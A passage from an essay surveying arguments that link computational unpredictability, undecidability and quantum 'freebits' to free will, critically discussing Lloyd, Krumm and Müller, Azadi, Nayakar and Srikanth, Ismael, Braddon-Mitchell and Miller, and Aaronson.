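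Holton's box could also have take-it-or-leave-it control if we added a second sensor, so that the circuit lit the other bulb only if the predictor had also pressed a button marked "threat". Such control is therefore at most one part of free will. Rummens and Cuypers conjecture that it is an essential part, and they leave the rest of the account for later work.

### The work of deciding

The physicist Seth Lloyd gave a computational argument in *A Turing Test for Free Will* (2012), which Krumm and Müller (2021) summarise in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*. Lloyd treats a decider as a Turing machine that receives a description of a problem and answers yes or no, or never answers. An argument like the halting proof shows that no program can predict what every decider will answer to every problem. If deciders have to answer within a time T, a program can make all the predictions,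 but the time-limited diagonal argument shows that it must sometimes take longer than T. So a decider has no general way to learn her decision in advance that takes less work than making it. Lloyd thinks this explains why most people regard themselves as free. His argument applies whether the decider is deterministic, guesses at random or uses quantum mechanics.

In Lloyd's test, a decider answers four questions about itself. Does it make decisions? Does it reach them by recursive reasoning, roughly the kind a computer program can carry out? Can it simulate, at least partly, its own behaviour and that of other deciders? Can it predict its own decisions in advance? A decider that answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will.

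Lloyd's test is therefore about whether an agent believes it is free. Wolfram had already explained the *apparent* freedom of the will in a similar way, suggesting that the brain follows definite laws but performs an irreducible computation. Selmer Bringsjord objected that a will can appear free without being free, and the same objection applies to treating Lloyd's test as a test of freedom itself.

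The theorem also limits only methods that work for every decider, so it doesn't show that any particular person is unpredictable. Lloyd accepts that some deciders are predictable all the time. A diner who studies the menu for ten minutes every Friday and always orders the soup can predict his order in a second. He would answer yes to Lloyd's last question, but his choice may be as free as anyone's.

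### Does a good simulation have to contain the agent?

Krumm and Müller look for a limit on prediction that bears on actual freedom. They imagine a cook, John, who lives in a deterministic, computable world. On some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One evening, researchers scan his apartment, including his brain, and use the data to simulate what he will do on a computer locked in a safe. If the simulation finishes before breakfast, they can show John that it predicted the omelette. If it finishes after breakfast, they can still show him that it reached the same result from the previous evening's data alone. In both cases, John may worry that his thoughts of his wife made no difference. Krumm and Müller conclude that the speed of the prediction is irrelevant to free will.

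Krumm and Müller think the important question is whether the simulation had to contain something that corresponds to John's thoughts. If it did, and if John is the pattern of his thoughts and emotions rather than the matter in his apartment, then the safe contained another copy of John, and he would still be the source of the decision. They call this computational sourcehood. A process has it if the only way to reproduce its outputs is typically to go through the same steps, however slowly.

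They conjecture that most processes have this property, because a universal machine can usually reproduce another machine's outputs only by simulating it step by step. A textbook universal machine works this way, storing the other machine's program, current state and tape on its own tape and updating them in a repeating cycle. Anyone who looks at the start of each cycle can read off the simulated machine's state.

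The conjecture can't be true of every machine. Suppose a machine computes an enormous prime number and halts without printing anything. A universal machine could check for this program and halt at once. It could do the same for infinitely many variants that only add conditions they never use. Krumm and Müller therefore claim only that the conjecture holds for a "sufficiently diverse" set of machines, a term they don't define exactly.

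It is also hard to define what it means for one machine to contain another. Krumm and Müller first require a simple function that reads the simulated machine's state from the state of the machine simulating it. But by this definition, a clock that stores John's starting data and adds one mark to its tape at every step simulates John. When the tape has a million marks, a function can compute John's state by running John's program for a million steps, even though the clock never runs the program itself. Limiting the function to a time proportional to the length of the tape doesn't rule out the clock, because a tape with a million marks allows the function about a million steps.

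A stricter limit would exclude some real simulations. Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that keeps the simulated tape encrypted and decrypts only the cells it is using. The machine goes through all of John's steps, but they argue informally that no simple function could read his state from it.

Finally, they propose that similar states of the simulated machine should correspond to similar states of the simulating machine. This excludes the clock, because changing one bit of John's state might require a completely different clock reading. But they have no rigorous definition of "similar", and the conjecture remains unproved.

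Even a proof might not settle much about John. The conjecture concerns machines that can imitate every other machine, and predicting one breakfast doesn't require that ability. A program that always prints "omelette" is right on some mornings without containing any thoughts about his wife. Typical programs, including ones that calculate taxes, would also have computational sourcehood. And if someone had implanted John's memories while he slept, a faithful simulation would contain those memories too, though we might doubt that the choice was really his. Krumm and Müller claim to capture only one aspect of free will, so other conditions could exclude such cases.

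### Does autonomy make an agent undecidable?

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, makes a stronger claim, that every truly autonomous system raises undecidable questions about its future. An agent is autonomous in Azadi's sense if it meets three conditions:

- Its current inputs don't completely determine its internal state.
- Its own internal logic helps to generate its actions.
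- It can read from its environment and write to it.

Azadi then constructs an agent that works like the moving head of a universal Turing machine and uses its environment as the tape. No program can decide, for every starting state, whether this agent will ever halt.

The construction shows that some agents that meet the conditions raise undecidable questions, but not that all do. For example, a heating controller meets all three conditions if it records how long the boiler has been on, uses this record to decide when to switch it off, and so changes the temperature it measures. If the controller and the room have finitely many states and follow deterministic rules, a simulation can determine whether they will ever do any given thing. Azadi's proof avoids such cases by also requiring that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals and by giving it an unlimited tape. Azadi acknowledges that the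 framework often assumes unlimited resources, which real systems lack.

Undecidability doesn't separate autonomous systems from others either. Some questions about the cellular automaton Rule 110 are undecidable, but a row of its cells has no goals. Azadi also says artificial intelligence can't have genuine autonomy, however complex it is, but nothing in the three conditions excludes a computer program.

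Two other steps in the paper seem mistaken. One proof relies on individual starting states for which the question is undecidable, but only a whole class of questions can be undecidable. Azadi also argues that a deterministic, irreducible system keeps generating new information, because the shortest description of its history, given its starting state, grows in proportion to time. But the program, the starting state and the number of steps are enough to describe the whole history, and a step count of one million takes only about 20 bits to write down.

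### A will that no program can compute

Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, use the halting theorem to argue that free will involves something beyond physics. They start from the dilemma that an agent has no real alternative if a rule determines its choice, and no control if nothing determines the choice, because it is then random.

Nayakar and Srikanth argue that fixed chances leave no room for libertarian free will either. Suppose that, under the laws of physics, someone has a 70 percent chance of telling the truth in a certain kind of situation. Over a million such situations, they will almost certainly tell the truth close to 70 percent of the time. If they were free to choose any pattern of truths and lies, they could depart from this share and so violate those laws. Nayakar and Srikanth conclude that free will must be a third kind of cause, besides determinism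 and chance.

In their model, an agent's nature pulls it one way and its understanding may recommend another. A number α between 0 and 1 measures the agent's power to follow its understanding. If understanding recommends the good option and nature the evil one, then

$$P(\text{good}) = \alpha$$

A saint with α = 1 always chooses the good, and so is both free and predictable. A "conscientious criminal" with α = ½ chooses it half the time, which Nayakar and Srikanth take as a sign of weak free will rather than a lack of it.

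The saint is a good example of predictable freedom, but it fits badly with the rest of their argument, which relies on unpredictability. They use a diagonal argument to show that no algorithm can predict every agent. They assume that everything physically accessible about an agent is computable and infer that the part responsible for free choice, which they call the mind, must be "extra-physical".

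The lack of a general predictor gives us no reason to think that any agent has an uncomputable part. The defiant agent in the proof is an ordinary program built from the supposed predictor, so a computer could run it.

Even if an agent had an uncomputable part, that might not give it free will. Nayakar and Srikanth describe free will as "a kind of uncomputable determinism", which a machine with a halting oracle could predict. An agent whose choices followed the digits of Chaitin's number Ω would be uncomputable, but only one future would be open to it. An incompatibilist has no reason to prefer this to ordinary determinism. Nayakar and Srikanth also accept that no experiment could demonstrate free will in their sense, and that a person can only experience it.

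### Ismael's open future

In *The Open Universe*, Ismael draws on the fact that an agent is part of the world it represents. She imagines a computer built to answer any factual question. If someone asks it whether its next answer will be "no", it can't truthfully answer "yes" or "no", though another computer could. Ismael calls this interference, because giving the answer changes the fact it describes. Interference can also make a forecast come true, as when an influential analyst predicts that a share price will rise and investors respond by buying.

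People interfere with forecasts of their own behavior whenever they use what they know to decide what to do. Suppose you settle on the cautious option, your partner says, "I knew you'd do that," and you angrily do the opposite. Ismael concludes that you can't form a stable belief about your decision before you make it, since you can use any forecast as a reason to do something else.

Interference has no direction in time, so Ismael uses thermodynamics to explain the direction. The universe began in a highly ordered state, so the present contains many detailed records of the past, such as footprints, but few comparable signs of the future. Actions also leave their records at later times. An agent making a decision therefore experiences the past as fixed and the future as something its decisions help to settle.

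Ismael argues that this openness is more than ignorance. When an obstacle hides an object from you, there is already a fact about the object, but you can't see it. Predicting your own decision is more like reaching for a floating object and pushing it away with the movement of your arm. She adds that, because nothing travels faster than light, everything that could have affected you so far still leaves many futures physically possible.

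Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2023), in *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences*, accept that an agent inside the universe can't, even in principle, predict it completely, but they doubt that this explains why the future feels open. While human experience was evolving, nobody could collect enough data or calculate fast enough to predict their surroundings in detail. If unpredictability explains the feeling, this practical limit was enough to produce it, and the limit in principle adds nothing to the explanation.

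Braddon-Mitchell and Miller also describe Pippa, an academic in Michigan who is considering a job in Hong Kong. After gathering information, she takes a tea break and realises that, given her psychology, she is almost certain to stay. She then resumes deliberating and decides to stay. One process in her mind predicted the outcome of another, and the prediction had no effect on the deliberation. They agree that a deliberating process can't predict its own result except by reaching it. But a person may contain many processes, some of which can predict others. They want to know whether people who can observe their own thinking with detachment also experience time differently.

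Ismael could reply that Pippa was still able to defy her forecast. But Pippa had no reason to use this ability, so it didn't make the forecast unreliable.

The main difficulty for free will is that a decision can be open relative to the facts an agent can collect but not relative to the complete state of the world. In a deterministic world, the complete state fixes Pippa's decision, even if that state includes light that hasn't reached her and nobody in the world could collect all the facts. A compatibilist can use Ismael's account to explain how decisions make a difference to the future. An incompatibilist thinks free will requires the complete state to leave more than one decision possible, and the account doesn't provide this. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller also treat whether limits on prediction make us free as a separate question.

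### Chance, luck and missing probabilities

Real chance does leave more than one future open, but it raises the other half of Nayakar and Srikanth's dilemma, which philosophers call the luck objection. Peter van Inwagen asks us to imagine that God repeatedly rewinds the world to the moment before someone decides whether to lie. If her chance of telling the truth is 0.7, she tells the truth in about 700 of a thousand replays and lies in the rest. Her character, reasons and thoughts up to that moment are the same every time, so nothing about her explains why she lies in some replays and not in others, and the difference seems to be luck.

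The libertarian Robert Kane replies that she may have reasons for both options and be trying to make both choices, so she acts for her own reasons whichever choice she makes. This is a good answer to the charge that an undetermined choice must be an accident, but it doesn't give her extra control over which effort succeeds.

Chance can even reduce control. An agent with a 0.999 chance of doing what it judges best is almost as reliable as one that is certain to do it, but the only alternative that chance gives it is to fail to act on its own judgement. This is less of a problem for Kane, who is mainly interested in decisions where the agent is torn between two options.

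The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agrees that ordinary chance isn't enough for freedom. A radioactive atom isn't free, for instance, even though nobody can predict when it will decay. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he proposes that freedom needs Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign a probability to what will happen. He speculates that some quantum states, which he calls freebits, have survived undisturbed since the early universe, that the laws of physics give no probabilities for them, and that they can influence events in the brain. A predictor couldn't copy freebits in advance, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied exactly. Aaronson would consider his proposal refuted if a machine could scan people harmlessly and then give well-calibrated probabilities for their choices.

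The luck objection still applies when no probabilities can be assigned. Suppose a hidden switch determines which bulb lights in Holton's box, and nobody has any basis for assigning probabilities to its positions. The box is unpredictable in the way Aaronson describes, but it still isn't free. If a freebit tips Pippa's decision, we need some reason to regard the decision as hers. Aaronson suggests we could think of her decision as determining what the freebit was, instead of the reverse. The physics may allow this description but doesn't require it.

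Aaronson presents Knightian uncertainty as necessary for freedom but not sufficient. The example of the neighbour's shed counts against even the claim that it is necessary. If your friends can give a well-calibrated 99 percent probability that you will help, this may only show that you are reliable.

### If the world is deterministic, and if it isn't

Most of these arguments depend less on determinism than we might expect.

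| Claim | In a deterministic world | In an indeterministic world |
|---|---|---|
| No general method predicts decisions with less work than deciding | True | True, even for deciders that toss coins |
| A typical agent is the computational source of its actions | Possible, but unproved | Needs restating, because a simulation may reproduce only the chances |
| Every autonomous agent raises undecidable questions | False for the heating controller | False for a controller whose few chances are easy to compute |
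| An uncomputable will acts from beyond physics | It would have to override the laws | It would have to override the chances |
| The future is open to a deciding agent | True relative to what the agent can know | True, and the complete state may leave it open too |
| Freedom needs unpredictability without probabilities | Freebits could exist in the world's initial state | Freebits could exist, but ordinary chances are not enough |

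Sourcehood changes the most if the decay of an atom can affect John's breakfast, because two perfect copies of him may then cook different meals. A simulation could contain every thought John has before he decides and still predict the wrong breakfast. Krumm and Müller's conjecture would have to be about reproducing the chances of his choices. Even if it were true, it would not make John the source of the difference between an omelette and soup.

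A compatibilist can accept a deterministic world and look for free will in how an agent responds to reasons, as Rummens and Cuypers do with take-it-or-leave-it control. The luck objection doesn't arise in that world. A libertarian needs both indeterminism and an answer to the luck objection, and an agent's inability to predict its own choice doesn't provide either.
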